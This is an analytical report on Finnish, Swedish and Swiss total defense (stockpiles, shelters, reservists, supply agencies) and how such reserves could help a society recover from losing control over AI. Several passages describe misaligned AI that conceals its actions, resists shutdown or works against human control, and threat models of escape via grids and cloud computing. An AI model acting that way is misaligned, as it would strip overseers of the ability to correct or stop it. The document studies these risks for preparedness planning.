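# Total defense models and recovery from loss of control over AI

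## What are total defense and loss of control over AI?

Total defense is a system in which armed forces, civil authorities, companies and citizens all have planned tasks in a war. It grew out of the total wars of the twentieth century, in which whole societies became targets. Finland, Sweden and Switzerland built well-known versions during the Cold War. Ukraine has had to assemble its own while fighting Russia.

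Loss of control over AI is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Total defense is a long-running attempt to keep a society going without the systems that normally feed, heat, police and govern it. Countries built it with human enemies in mind, but it is relevant to AI because a loss of control could also leave people without those systems.

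### Total defense and the terms around it

Swedish law has perhaps the simplest definition of total defense. *The Swedish Total Defence Concept* (Bohlin, 2025) gives it as the activities needed to prepare Sweden for war, with a military part and a civil part. Bohlin, writing as Sweden's minister for civil defense, includes in the civil part command structures, energy, food, drinking water, transport, electronic communications, financial services, health care, and the care of children and old people. Civil defense in this sense is everything non-military that protects people and keeps essential services running. The term "civil defense" used to be narrower. *A Research Agenda for Contemporary Total Defence* (Pursiainen, 2026) traces it to air-raid precautions, shelters and warning systems for non-combatants, to which Cold War planners added mass evacuation in case of nuclear war.

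Finland uses a wider concept, comprehensive security, which covers all serious disruptions, not only war. Authorities, businesses, organizations and citizens share the work of maintaining what Finnish policy calls the vital functions of society, such as leadership, supply and internal security. According to the Security Committee's *Concept for comprehensive security* (2025), threats to these functions arise from human action, technological developments and natural causes. The Swedish Armed Forces call armed attack "the defining scenario" on their page *Total defence*. On a plain reading, the Finnish concept already covers a disaster caused by AI, whereas Sweden would have to respond with capacity meant for war. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Swedish planners also expect their war preparations to help in peacetime crises.

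Finland's stockpiling authority, the National Emergency Supply Agency, defines security of supply as ensuring, in severe disruptions and emergencies, the livelihood of the population and the production, services and infrastructure that the economy and national defense need. For a long time this mostly meant having enough supplies such as grain. The agency's page *Methods and tools* now lists contingency planning, continuity management (arrangements that keep an organization running through a disruption) and international agreements alongside stockpiles.

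### From total war to the revival after 2022

Parts of Sweden's total defense system are older than its name. Sweden passed laws in 1937 and 1938 that set up an inspectorate for air-raid protection and a commission for evacuating threatened areas. It merged the two into a Civil Defence Board in 1944, according to The Local. The term "total defense" appeared in Sweden at the start of the 1950s, according to OSW, the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw. It meant putting all of a country's human, material and moral resources behind an armed effort. By the 1960s some people already preferred "comprehensive defense", because "total" reminded them of totalitarianism and total war.

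Total defense suited small countries without allies. *Resilience through total defence* (Wrange, Bengtsson and Brommesson, 2024) names Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia as the non-aligned states that first developed it. None of them could match a great power's army, but each could make an invasion slow and expensive, partly by keeping its society working under attack. At an event described by the Security Committee (2025), Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, similarly said that Finns concluded from the Second World War that they could only cope by acting together.

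After 1990 the threat seemed to have gone, and most of these countries cut back. Bohlin writes that Sweden had spent about fifty years building a system around one scenario, which stopped being plausible when the Berlin Wall fell. Sweden then spent some fifteen years dismantling the system, especially its civil side. In December 2015 the government ordered planning to resume. Its decision, *Uppdrag till Försvarsmakten och MSB avseende totalförsvarsplanering* (2015), notes that Sweden had done no systematic planning for a long time, although much of the old legislation was still in force.

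Finland, by contrast, kept the military core of its total defense. *Finnish Defense "Left of Bang"* (Raitasalo, 2023) describes how the old concept slowly lost its meaning in the 1990s and gave way to comprehensive security, which the government first set out formally in 2003. While other European states moved to small professional forces for missions abroad, Finland kept conscription, continued to buy tanks by the hundred, and sized its forces to defend the whole country. Raitasalo, a colonel at the Finnish National Defence University, attributes this partly to Russia's military strength, which remained large even in its worst years, and partly to the fact that a country can get rid of a capability in a few years but needs years or decades to build one. His argument is about armies, but if it also holds for stocks and trained civilians, as Sweden's experience suggests, a country has to start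 preparing before any loss of control over AI.

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought total defense back. Research on it grew too. Pursiainen counted 65 English-language articles and chapters with "total defence" in the title between 2000 and 2025, 50 of them from 2022 or later. The same review sorts countries by how far the doctrine shapes their policy. Finland is a "sustainer", which never dismantled its system. Sweden is a "rebuilder", Switzerland is a "former practitioner" that is reconsidering, and Ukraine is a "latecomer" that had to build its system in wartime. Pursiainen calls the classification tentative, and the evidence for it is uneven, with 21 entries for Sweden and only one for Ukraine. The classification is also based on doctrine, and a country that has dropped the doctrine can still have its shelters.

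### What these systems keep in reserve

Recovery depends less on doctrine than on what a country physically has and who knows how to use it. Total defense systems keep four kinds of capacity.

Stocks are the simplest. They consist of grain, fuel, medicines and other goods that a country sets aside in case it cannot make or import them later. Sweden, for instance, has stockpiled medical products for treating trauma.

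Protected places are mostly shelters. Bohlin writes that Sweden has around 64,000 shelters, with room for some 7 million people. Finland's shelters could hold about 65% of its residents when OSW published its study.

Trained people are Finland's largest reserve. More than 70% of Finnish men spend between six months and a year in the military, according to Raitasalo, and nearly a million people belong to the reserve. Practically every household therefore has at least one reservist, a civilian with military training whom the state can call up. Sweden adds a civilian obligation. The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency explains in *Heightened state of alert* that once the government has declared such an alert, the state can call on all residents between the ages of 16 and 70, whatever their citizenship. For many, this would mean staying in their ordinary job if it is essential to the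 country.

The last kind is organizations outside the state. Companies run many of the services that civil defense has to protect, and voluntary associations train people and give them somewhere to go when they want to help. Finland's National Defence Training Association, for example, gives citizens a way to contribute to defense.

This is little use in a crisis unless it is independent, meaning that it still works when the main system has failed or fallen under an opponent's control. *The Strategic Environment and Planning Assumptions for Swedish Total Defence, 2025–2030* (2026), by the Swedish Armed Forces and the civil defense agency, sets out how long this independence should last. Total defense as a whole should sustain operations for at least three months of a major war in Europe, and within that time civil bodies must be able to manage on their own resources for at least two weeks.

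A system can also be independent of one thing and still depend on another. A fuel depot helps a country when tankers can't reach its ports, but it can't supply fuel during a power cut if its pumps need grid electricity. A voluntary association may be free to act without a ministry's permission but still reach its members over the same mobile network as the ministry. Cold War planners prepared for bombing, blockade and invasion, so they made their reserves independent of the things that bombs and blockades destroy or cut off. Finding out whether those reserves are also independent of computers and AI requires checking each system. Sometimes that independence will come from a fallback, a slower or simpler way of providing a service, such as paper records in a hospital.

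### Loss of control over AI

The definition at the start of this section comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarize research on general-purpose AI with guidance from over 100 experts. Concern about losing control over AI goes back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Some experts consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity, for example through access to power grids, financial systems or cloud computing. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant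 abilities, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control. They also reported that the length of task AI agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such judgements become outdated quickly.

The difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" determines whether preparation can help with recovery. If people cannot regain control, there is no recovery to prepare for, and stockpiled food only delays the end. If they can regain it, but only with extreme harm, the amount of harm depends partly on what they did beforehand. Suppose that the only way to stop an uncontrolled system is to switch off the data centers and networks it runs on, and that hospitals, payments and food deliveries depend on the same ones. A country that can live without them for a month can take that step, but one that would be in serious trouble after three days may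 hesitate until the step no longer works. This is an inference that no country has tested, but it is the strongest reason for including total defense in a discussion of AI.

The 2025 edition of the report instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out that this phrase left unclear whether cases where recovery is very difficult but possible would count as a loss of control. The newer wording includes such cases.

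Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. If total defense has a role, it is presumably in the bounded cases, since a deviation does not require it and nobody would be left to use it after extinction.

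Nobody knows how large that middle group is. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Four of the 12 end in extinction. The other eight include disrupted infrastructure, engineered pandemics, a cyber incident and a large war, which look much like the emergencies that civil defense already plans for. That is mildly encouraging, though the count reflects which scenarios researchers have chosen to write about, not how likely they are.

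The three degrees rank events by severity and by how hard it is to contain the AI system, which means stopping it from acting or spreading, for instance by cutting its computing power or network connections. They do not cover recovery, which means restoring essential services and human decision-making afterwards. Recovery could take years even if a country contained the AI in a week.

### Opposition and dependence

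People can lose control of AI in more than one way. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the case in which an AI system actively works against human control, usually because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A small experiment shows how an AI can learn an unintended goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A far more capable system with a wrong goal might conceal what it was doing or resist a shutdown.

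Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from a passive loss of control, in which no AI system opposes anyone, but people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and important services that they can no longer direct what happens. Some researchers call the slow form "gradual disempowerment". There is some evidence for its first steps. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumors without AI support after working with it for three months. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These effects are still far from a society that cannot run itself, and Bengio and colleagues describe the research on declining skills as being at an early stage.

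Control can also fail because connected systems disrupt one another. Stix and colleagues warn of failures that cascade through linked AI and non-AI systems, and of malfunctions that would happen even if every AI had the goals its makers intended. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) take this idea furthest in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and conclude that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. Under such a broad definition, losses of control have existed for a long time, so the definition is a poor basis for warnings. It does draw attention to what people can still do for themselves, which total defense tries to preserve.

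A state could fully automate its policing, its administration and its supply of food and energy. If the machines then stopped working or stopped obeying, there might be no officers left to keep order, no clerks who know how to ration by hand, and no drivers for the trucks. A state with total defense keeps such people available in case of war with other humans, at considerable expense and even though it mostly doesn't need them. Would they also help a society recover from a loss of control over AI?

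## How does Finland keep society running when normal systems fail?

When normal systems fail in Finland, ministries, municipalities and companies keep doing their usual jobs in worse conditions, rather than handing over to a separate crisis government. Most of the Finnish system consists of preparations meant to make this possible, such as stockpiles, contracts, exercises and many standing committees.

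### Everyone keeps their job

The Finnish Government's overall plan, the *Security Strategy for Society* (2025), lists seven vital functions: leadership; international and EU activities; defense capability; internal security; the economy, infrastructure and security of supply; the functional capacity of the population and services; and psychological resilience. "Functional capacity" mostly means the health care, social security and education that keep people able to look after themselves. "Psychological resilience" is the ability to withstand the stress of a crisis and recover from it. For this, the government relies on schools, news media, religious communities and sports clubs, among others.

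The Security Committee counts 56 strategic tasks under these functions. They include safeguarding the supply of energy and water, holding elections, ensuring proper housing, keeping youth work going and, last on the list, recovery. Each task belongs to one or more ministries, and the first ministry named coordinates the work and reports on it. The strategy describes duties that already exist in laws, agreements and voluntary work and creates no new ones, so adopting it did not by itself add equipment or staff.

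Whoever is responsible for something in normal times stays responsible for it in a crisis, with the same organization and, wherever possible, the same legal powers. Finns call this the competent authority principle. Other bodies support them but don't take over. This means nobody has to learn a new chain of command in the middle of a disaster, but when a crisis cuts across many fields, it isn't obvious who is in charge.

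The Security Committee fills part of that gap. *The Legal Foundations of Finland's Model of Comprehensive Security* (Paasonen and Widlund, 2026) describes it as a permanent body, attached to the Ministry of Defence, that meets about once a month and helps ministries coordinate their preparations. It can offer expertise during an emergency, but managing the emergency remains the job of the government and the competent authorities.

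When ordinary powers are not enough, the Emergency Powers Act on Finlex, Finland's legal database, lets the government bring additional powers into use by decree for up to six months. The government must first declare, in cooperation with the president, that emergency conditions exist. These include serious threats to energy, water, food, medicine and payments, and to public authorities' ability to make decisions, according to the text of the act on Legislationline. Because the conditions describe what has stopped working, a failure caused by AI could presumably meet them too.

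The strategy also distinguishes disruptions from crises. Disruptions are frequent and limited, and people can often handle them by following existing plans. Crises are rare and threaten society as a whole, and plans alone are seldom enough to resolve them. Since nobody can prepare for each crisis separately, the government emphasizes general resilience. The strategy's examples of threats range from power failures to mass migration and war, but do not include AI.

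### Companies and the supply agency

Companies own most of the infrastructure that society depends on, so the state cannot keep the vital functions going alone. The state has long worked with business. Paasonen and Widlund point to two 1958 laws, one on civil protection and one on emergency stockpiles. Courses in civil protection began the next year, and industry set up its own board to improve how companies prepared.

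The National Emergency Supply Agency now organizes this cooperation. It had only 103 employees in 2024, but about 1,500 companies and other organizations belonged to its network, according to Hagelstam's *Security of supply and resilience in a changing security environment* (2025). Hagelstam, the agency's director of international affairs, counts 27 "pools". Each is a voluntary group of companies and authorities from one industry, such as electricity, ports or retail, that exchange information about threats and train together.

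The agency signs contracts with companies when voluntary cooperation isn't enough. A company may agree to hold stocks, reserve some of its production capacity, or prepare to switch to making something else. The law also sets minimum requirements. For example, critical operators must assess their risks, keep a resilience plan and report disruptions, as the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health explains in *Critical Infrastructure Protection and Crisis Resilience Act*.

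Some of the National Emergency Supply Agency's measures are clearly fallbacks, such as the coal plant at Meri-Pori and the peat stockpiles that Hagelstam lists. The agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025* concedes that burning fossil fuels or peat is far from ideal for the climate, but says Finland may have to do so in an emergency.

The annual review reports that the pools' member organizations showed a strong commitment to voluntary preparedness in 2024 and 2025, and that many would like more exercises. But these answers come only from organizations that had already joined, and they don't show how well those organizations perform in exercises. The pools have also been slow to reflect how much now depends on computers. The agency decided to set up a separate sector for the digital society, with four new pools and the existing media pool, only after a study in August 2025.

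Finland's new Security of Supply Act, in force since April 1, 2026, turned the National Emergency Supply Agency from a public body into a government agency and made its staff public servants. The agency explains in *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026) that its old status no longer suited an organization with significant public powers. The Finnish Government's bill for the act (2025) also proposed clearer procedures for setting up and releasing the state's emergency stocks, and legal provisions on reserving production and other capacity.

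The new Security of Supply Act left responsibility as spread out as before. Each ministry is responsible for security of supply in its own field, while the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment coordinates the work and supervises the National Emergency Supply Agency. All ministries have a seat in a new steering group. Companies, authorities and organizations also meet in the National Emergency Supply Council, chaired by the chief executive of the telecommunications company Elisa, as the agency reports in *New Security of Supply Act enters into force* (2026).

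The agency pays for all this from two sources. The national budget covers its running costs of about €25 million a year, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding*. The National Emergency Supply Fund pays for stocks and other practical measures. It holds about €2 billion, mostly in grain, fuel and other goods rather than cash. With the government's permission, the fund can borrow up to €600 million more.

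The fund's income comes from a stockpile fee. Finland used to collect the fee mainly on fossil fuels, but the new act moved it to electricity and raised it. The fee brought in €38 million in 2024, and the agency expects €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027. Even €92 million is less than €20 a year for each of Finland's 5.6 million people. The cost is this low only because earlier generations bought most of the stocks, so a country starting from nothing would also have to find the €2 billion.

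### How long would the stocks last?

In April 2026 the state's emergency stocks held enough food grain for nine months of normal consumption, and Finland had enough fuel for at least five months. The National Emergency Supply Agency published these figures in *Finland has no shortage of fuels or grain* (2026) because a war in the Middle East had raised fears of shortages.

Finland's emergency grain stockpile used to cover six months. In December 2022 the agency announced that it would buy about two and a half months' worth more, and it then bought grain every week from registered Finnish suppliers (*Procurement of additional grain for emergency stockpiles completed*). Finland also grows all the food grain it needs, so the stockpile could last much longer if harvests were poor but did not fail completely. People can eat the grain, however, only if mills, bakeries and trucks are working, or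 if someone has found a way to do without them.

Finland's fuel stock includes both state-owned reserves and fuel that companies must hold. Importers have to store two months' worth of their average net imports from the previous year, according to the International Energy Agency's *Compulsory Stockholding of Imported Fuels*. Finland's refinery can also make considerably more fuel than the country uses, as long as crude oil keeps arriving from the North Sea.

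Manufacturers and importers must hold between three and ten months' worth of medicines, depending on the drug, and hospitals have obligations of their own. The official list had 1,350 products in May 2025, according to the Finnish Government's proposal for an *Act amending the Act on Mandatory Reserve Supplies of Medicines*. The stocks must be in Finland. In return, the supply fund pays companies interest on the money tied up in the stocks, a total of about €5.4 million in 2025.

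On any given day, however, some of these medicines are missing. The Finnish Medicines Agency gave companies and hospitals 406 permits to go below the required level in 2025, nearly all because of temporary shortages. In most years since 2021, the typical permit allowed a shortfall of between 21% and 50%. In 2024 most permits allowed between 81% and 100%, so the reserves of those products could be almost empty. Most shortfalls lasted less than three months, and it makes sense to use a reserve when patients need it. But if a crisis began during a shortfall, the missing drugs would likely be hard to replace because they were already hard to buy.

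The stocks are spread around the country. The Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness* reports that the state's goods are in many warehouses, most of them privately owned, at locations the agency does not disclose. Local farmers and cooperatives help manage the reserves. Népszava's *Finnország minden válságra tartalékokat halmoz fel, az Európai Unió is tanulna tőle* describes a granary in the village of Mustio where a family that has farmed for sixteen generations stores seed. Spreading the goods out makes them difficult to bomb. But because the locations are secret, people who live next to a warehouse may not know it is there, and would need someone with a list of the sites to tell them.

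*Så länge räcker beredskapslagren* (Eriksson, 2026) gives the same figures of nine and five months to readers on Åland, a Finnish group of islands in the Baltic, but adds a warning from the supply agency's contact person for Åland that the islands' isolation remains a great vulnerability. The figures are national averages, so they don't show how long supplies on Åland would last if the ferries stopped.

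The stocks mainly provide time. In April 2026 the National Emergency Supply Agency (2026) published a scenario to help companies prepare for a war on Finnish territory. In it, the government releases stocks so that companies can change what they produce and how they deliver it. If the war drags on, permanent solutions replace temporary ones, and people put reliability before efficiency, choosing equipment they can repair and run inside the country over whatever is cheapest. The same sequence would presumably follow a loss of control over AI. Five months of fuel would give people five months to rebuild ways of working without the failed systems, provided that some of them still knew how to do so.

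The agency acknowledges that water utilities need better backup systems, that grocery shops need to cope better with disruptions, and that farms need a more secure supply of fertilizer. Its latest cybersecurity survey, based on interviews with a record 140 companies, found that their abilities had not improved since 2022, although cybercrime had grown. A stock that would last five months in one emergency will also run down faster if two happen at once, and Väätäinen (2026), in *Climate risks could multiply disruptions to Finland’s security of supply*, reports that climate change is making simultaneous disruptions more likely.

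### Reservists, shelters and volunteers

Most of Finland's trained people got their training through conscription. A little over 20,000 conscripts complete their service each year, and a few tens of thousands of reservists return for refresher training. In a war, the armed forces would have about 280,000 soldiers, so most of the nearly one million reservists have no wartime post in them.

The soldiers in Finland's wartime army would be the same people who drive trucks and repair power lines in peacetime, so mobilizing them would take them away from jobs that keep society running. A loss of control over AI might not involve an enemy army, in which case the state could leave most reservists where they are and ask them to do other things, such as guard a warehouse or deliver messages by hand. This suggestion is an inference, and nobody has trained reservists for this particular emergency. But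 they are used to working in organized groups under orders, and they live in every part of the country.

However, the armed forces could not carry on if civilian society collapsed. According to the government's strategy, their medical care depends on civilian hospitals. They get many other resources through agreements with companies, and conscription relies on high public willingness to defend the country.

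By the mid-2020s Finland had about 50,500 shelters, with places for 4.8 million people, or roughly 85% of the population. OSW had reported a lower share. Owners of larger buildings have to build and maintain most of these shelters. The shelters protect people from bombs, collapsing buildings and radiation, so they would help if an uncontrolled AI started or worsened a war, but they would do little if food deliveries stopped.

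The state puts a lot of effort into making sure that important people know one another. Since 1961 it has invited senior politicians, officials, business leaders, journalists and heads of organizations to national defense courses that last several weeks. Regional courses do the same for people who run things locally. The strategy lists the national courses and large exercises as good practices because they bring together people who would have to cooperate in a crisis and help them see where their plans don't fit together. The effects of the courses are hard to measure, but a hospital director who has spent three weeks with the head of the power company is probably more likely to get a generator from them. If a phone call might be fake, the two can also meet and recognize each other.

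About fifty organizations belong to the Voluntary Rescue Service, which the Finnish Red Cross coordinates. Its members search for missing people, give first aid and look after evacuees when the authorities ask them to. In a large emergency, many untrained people will also want to help, and the strategy leaves it to established organizations to direct them. Local groups could do much of this work without computers, but they are used to waiting for an official request, so the authorities would still need a way to send one.

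### What people have at home

Before any of this help arrives, people have to manage on their own. Local authorities and civil society organizations jointly recommend that every household be able to do so for 72 hours. In *Stockpile*, Martat, a Finnish home economics organization, advises people to buy more of what they normally eat, use it and replace it, rather than keep a separate store of survival food.

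Finland's emergency advice centers on water, food and reliable information, according to *In Finland, emergency preparedness starts with three essentials* (Lahti, 2026). The Guardian's *Finland is ready for the next crisis* (2025) recommends a longer list: five liters of bottled water per person, dry food that keeps well, a first aid kit, iodine tablets, a flashlight, a power bank, a portable stove, toilet paper, duct tape and a battery-powered radio. The radio may be the most useful item if people can't reach the internet or don't trust what they find there. The government's thorough emergency guide, in *Military conflicts and civil defence* on Suomi.fi, has sections on epidemics, air raids, cyberattacks and more. Because the guide is online, people may need a printed copy to read it during a power cut.

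Finns are less well prepared than their reputation suggests. In a 2025 survey for the Finnish National Rescue Association, 54% of people said their household met the 72-hour recommendation. But the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Overall situational picture of security of supply 16 December 2025* (2025) reports that around one in three of those who considered themselves well prepared had not prepared for a long power cut or a break in the water supply. If the people who considered themselves well prepared were the same 54%, only about 36% of the population was ready for the emergencies in which a home supply matters most. These figures are also based on people's own estimates, which nobody checked.

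### Three weeks without power or payments

Suppose that a Finnish town of 20,000 people loses electricity and card payments one morning in January, and both stay down for three weeks. The rest of the country is unaffected. The rules, stocks and projects described above give a fair idea of what would happen.

At first nobody takes charge of the town as a whole. The electricity company looks for the fault. The municipality activates its contingency plan and tries to keep the water running. The wellbeing services county, a regional body responsible for health care, social care and rescue services, makes sure its hospital has emergency power and starts moving patients who depend on machines at home. The police keep order. Each has a plan, has probably practiced it with the others, and doesn't have to wait for the national government to tell it what its job is.

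Based on the survey, about 10,800 of the town's people would say they can manage for three days, and perhaps 7,200 of them would have thought about a long power cut. Even the best prepared have covered only three of the 21 days. Their five liters of water are nearly gone by the third evening. The heating has also stopped in many buildings because the pumps need electricity, so the municipality opens a heated school or sports hall. Volunteers knock on doors to find old people who live alone.

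Buying food is the next problem. The town's shops are full when the power fails, but their tills, doors and freezers no longer work, and people can't spend the money in their accounts there. Shopkeepers can accept cash until customers run out of it, then write down what people owe. This requires paper, enough staff and permission from a head office that may never have considered the matter. Finland is developing national backup systems for payments, but these will not help a shop that has no power.

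To address this weakness, the supply agency and grocery companies have started a project to create a network of shops and fuel stations that stay open in a crisis, with emergency generators to keep fuel flowing. According to the agency's annual review, the project would test its solutions in the southeastern region of Kymenlaakso during 2026, so a town there might do better than one elsewhere. The agency also published guides to electricity shortages and emergency power in 2025 and ran five exercises that brought several industries together.

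In the second week, generators need more fuel. Finland has five months' worth, but there can still be local shortages. When the fuel chain Teboil ran into difficulties in late 2025, drivers went to other companies' stations, and some of those ran out for a time. The agency saw no threat to the country's supply. Somebody in the town has to decide whether the next tanker goes to the hospital, the waterworks or the supermarket. Similarly, importers may have months of insulin in a warehouse, but the pharmacy needs a delivery, refrigeration and a way to check who should get it.

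In Hagelstam's outline of how a disruption develops over several weeks, companies lead at first, then companies and authorities together, and finally the state. The agency keeps its strongest measures, such as releasing fuel, food and medicines from its stocks, for severe situations. A single town would probably not need them, and the government would be unlikely to declare emergency conditions for it, since ordinary laws already let the authorities help one another. Trucks could bring generators, water and food from the next town, and anyone able to leave could stay with relatives.

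That outside help makes three weeks bearable, but a larger failure would take it away. If the same thing happened in two hundred towns at once, the generators in the next town would already be in use, and there would not be enough tankers. In the agency's war scenario, responsibility for finding solutions moves increasingly to citizens, organizations, companies and local bodies. The agency followed the scenario in October 2026 with *Lessons from Ukraine for Finland’s Security of Supply*, a study of how Ukrainians keep daily life going. An uncontrolled AI running on many networks, or an attempt to stop it by switching those networks off, would probably disrupt many towns at once.

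## What do Switzerland's shelters and militia provide?

Finland has shelters for most of its people, while Switzerland aims to have a place in an underground shelter for every resident. Switzerland also relies on a militia made up mainly of part-time citizen soldiers, and on companies that hold stocks of essential goods. Much of what it built during the Cold War remains, and the law still requires people to add to it.

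### A place underground for everyone

Switzerland built its shelters in response to the bombing of cities in the Second World War and the nuclear weapons that followed. In May 1959, 62.3% of voters, all of them men, approved a civil protection clause in the constitution, according to Auf der Maur's *Shelters*. A law followed in 1963. It guarantees a shelter place to each of the country's 9 million residents, including foreigners and refugees, according to Reuters' *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network* (2024).

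The Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS) counts around 370,000 private and public shelters. In principle they have room for everyone, but some inner cities and outlying areas still have too few places, while certain tourist resorts have more places than residents. Most shelters are in the basements of ordinary houses and apartment blocks and hold between five and fifty people. In normal times, people use them as wine cellars, storerooms or playrooms.

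When a municipality has too few shelter places, anyone putting up a residential building has to build, equip and maintain a shelter in it. The duty normally starts at 38 rooms, which require about 25 places. If the area already has enough places, or a shelter is technically impossible, the owner instead pays a replacement fee of 1,400 Swiss francs per place, or 35,000 francs for 25 places. Municipalities can spend this money on public shelters, such as those under schools, and on renovating old ones.

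The fee used to be between 400 and 800 francs, which was too low according to VBS's *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (2025), the defense ministry's explanation of the new rules. A shelter place costs on average 1,400 francs more than the same space in an ordinary cellar, so paying the fee was cheaper for owners than building. The homeowners' association still thought the new fee was too high and asked for a range of 465 to 930 francs.

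Swiss shelters are largely standardized. The floor, walls, ceiling and blast door are made of reinforced concrete, and the door weighs about 500 kilograms. An emergency exit or escape tunnel lets people out if the building above collapses. Fresh air comes in through a blast valve and a pre-filter, and a blower pushes it through a gas filter that protects against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. If the power fails, people can crank the ventilation by hand, although Auf der Maur warns that this is back-breaking work. In this respect a Swiss shelter is independent capacity, since neither the door nor the crank needs electricity or a computer.

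People could stay in the shelters for weeks, but BABS plans for short, repeated stays of a few hours to a few days. Shelters only have to contain bunk beds and dry toilets, and some older ones lack even those. Residents have to bring their own food and can't cook it on alcohol or gas stoves, because these could start a fire and use up oxygen. The government advises everyone to keep a week's food and nine liters of water at home. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, wants to shut down the FM emergency radio system, according to save.ch's *Federal Council modernizes alerting of the population*.

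Owners have five days to clear out a shelter and make it usable. That works if a war builds up slowly, but not in a sudden disaster. On November 1, 1986, agricultural chemicals caught fire at the Schweizerhalle industrial site near Basel and sent a toxic cloud over the city. Shelters with gas filters should have been the right place to go, but they were not ready, so people had to stay in their homes.

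Like Finland's shelters, these could save lives in a war caused by an uncontrolled AI. Their gas filters would presumably also help against a chemical or biological weapon if people had enough warning, but the shelters would help much less in a pandemic that lasted for months. They also would not restore any services, so people who came out after a week would find the power supply and payment system still broken, and would have eaten their household stocks.

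In an underground store at Heimiswil, near Bern, Switzerland keeps microfilm records of its buildings, documents, works of art and other cultural property so that people could reconstruct them if they were destroyed. The film should last 500 years, and a person can read it with a lamp and a lens. A country worried about losing its digital records could store land registers or repair manuals in the same way, though Switzerland did not set up the archive for that purpose.

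### Counting shelters and checking them

Not every shelter is usable. Local authorities inspect each one at least once every ten years. In December 2024 Reuters watched inspectors check a shelter under an apartment block in the village of Bercher, in the canton of Vaud. The door wouldn't close, and the escape tunnel was full of cobwebs and led to a deep manhole without a ladder. The head of the team declared the shelter unusable and gave the owner a year to repair it or pay 800 francs for each resident's place in a public shelter. These were simple faults that were easy to notice, but officials may not have inspected the shelter for ten years.

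Inspectors can't find every fault this way. The gas filter is sealed, so they can't tell by looking whether it would still stop gas, and running the ventilation briefly doesn't prove that it would keep working. VBS estimates that the concrete lasts 80 to 100 years but most components only 40, and some shelters are already more than 40 years old.

The Federal Council therefore changed the rules on October 22, 2025, and the changes took effect on January 1, 2026. BABS's *Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025) lists the main ones:

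- Owners who extend or convert a building, and so create new living space, now have to build a shelter or pay the fee, just as for a new building.
- Where there are too few places, cantons can also require shelters in buildings with fewer than 38 rooms.
- The fee is now 1,400 francs per place.
- Ventilation, filters, seals and other components must be replaced after 40 years.
- Public shelters without beds and dry toilets must get them.

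Under these rules, some worn-out filters could still be in place around 2040. Shelters are inspected every ten years, and a canton can wait until the next inspection to record that a shelter is too old. The replacement may then take another five years.

Switzerland plans to spend about 220 million francs on renewing command posts and civil protection facilities. The money is not for the cellars where most people would shelter, although press reports have often presented the plan as a modernization of the country's shelters in general. About 800 of the posts and facilities are at least 40 years old. VBS expects the cantons to give up roughly three quarters of them and to renew the other 200 over 15 years, at about 1.1 million francs each. The existing budget of 9 million francs a year would have covered only 135 million over that period, so the Federal Council approved an increase in steps,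 to 15 million a year from 2029.

The cantons hold about 880 million francs in replacement fees for household and public shelters, or less than 100 francs for each of the 9 million places. Nobody knows whether this is enough, because BABS has no reliable figures on the shelters' age or condition. VBS points out that many cantons charged less than they could have and that some of the money went to other purposes. Most cantons reject the idea that they should pay for any shortfall. Switzerland has one shelter place per resident, but until the new inspections produce better data, little is known about how many of those places would work.

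A shelter only helps people who can reach it. Many Swiss commute and would be far from their assigned shelter during a midday air raid. Several groups raised this problem when the government consulted them on the new rules, and BABS is working on a plan for it.

The underground hospitals are in worse shape than the shelters. Auf der Maur counts more than 50,000 protected beds in them. But Crucitti (2026) reports in *Marode Bunker* that many of the hospitals are now outdated or used for other purposes, such as storage or housing asylum seekers. The federal government plans to spend up to 1.5 billion francs on new ones.

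### Soldiers who go home

Military service is compulsory for Swiss men and voluntary for women. Most recruits train for 18 weeks and then return for six repeat courses of about three weeks each, spread over several years. Between courses they are civilians and usually keep their rifles at home, although the army decided in 2007 to keep nearly all the ammunition in its own stores. In 2011 voters rejected a proposal to move the rifles to armories.

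*Armee verliert jährlich 12'000 Soldaten* (Campell, 2026) reports that the Swiss army had 147,017 members in October 2026. The army considers this sufficient because it needs at least 100,000 for an operation. But almost 12,000 people leave early each year, mostly for civilian service, the longer alternative for conscientious objectors. The army expects to have fewer than 130,000 members by 2030. In June 2026 voters approved a reform that makes it harder to switch to civilian service. Finland, with less than two thirds of Switzerland's population, plans for a wartime army almost twice as large.

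The army loses men who choose civilian service, but they may still help the country recover from a failure of AI. They work in hospitals and care homes and on environmental projects, and a society whose automated systems had stopped working would need carers at least as much as soldiers.

The militia would probably contribute most to recovery through its mix of military and civilian skills, as with Finland's reservists. Calling up its members would have the same drawback, since many of them do civilian jobs that may matter more.

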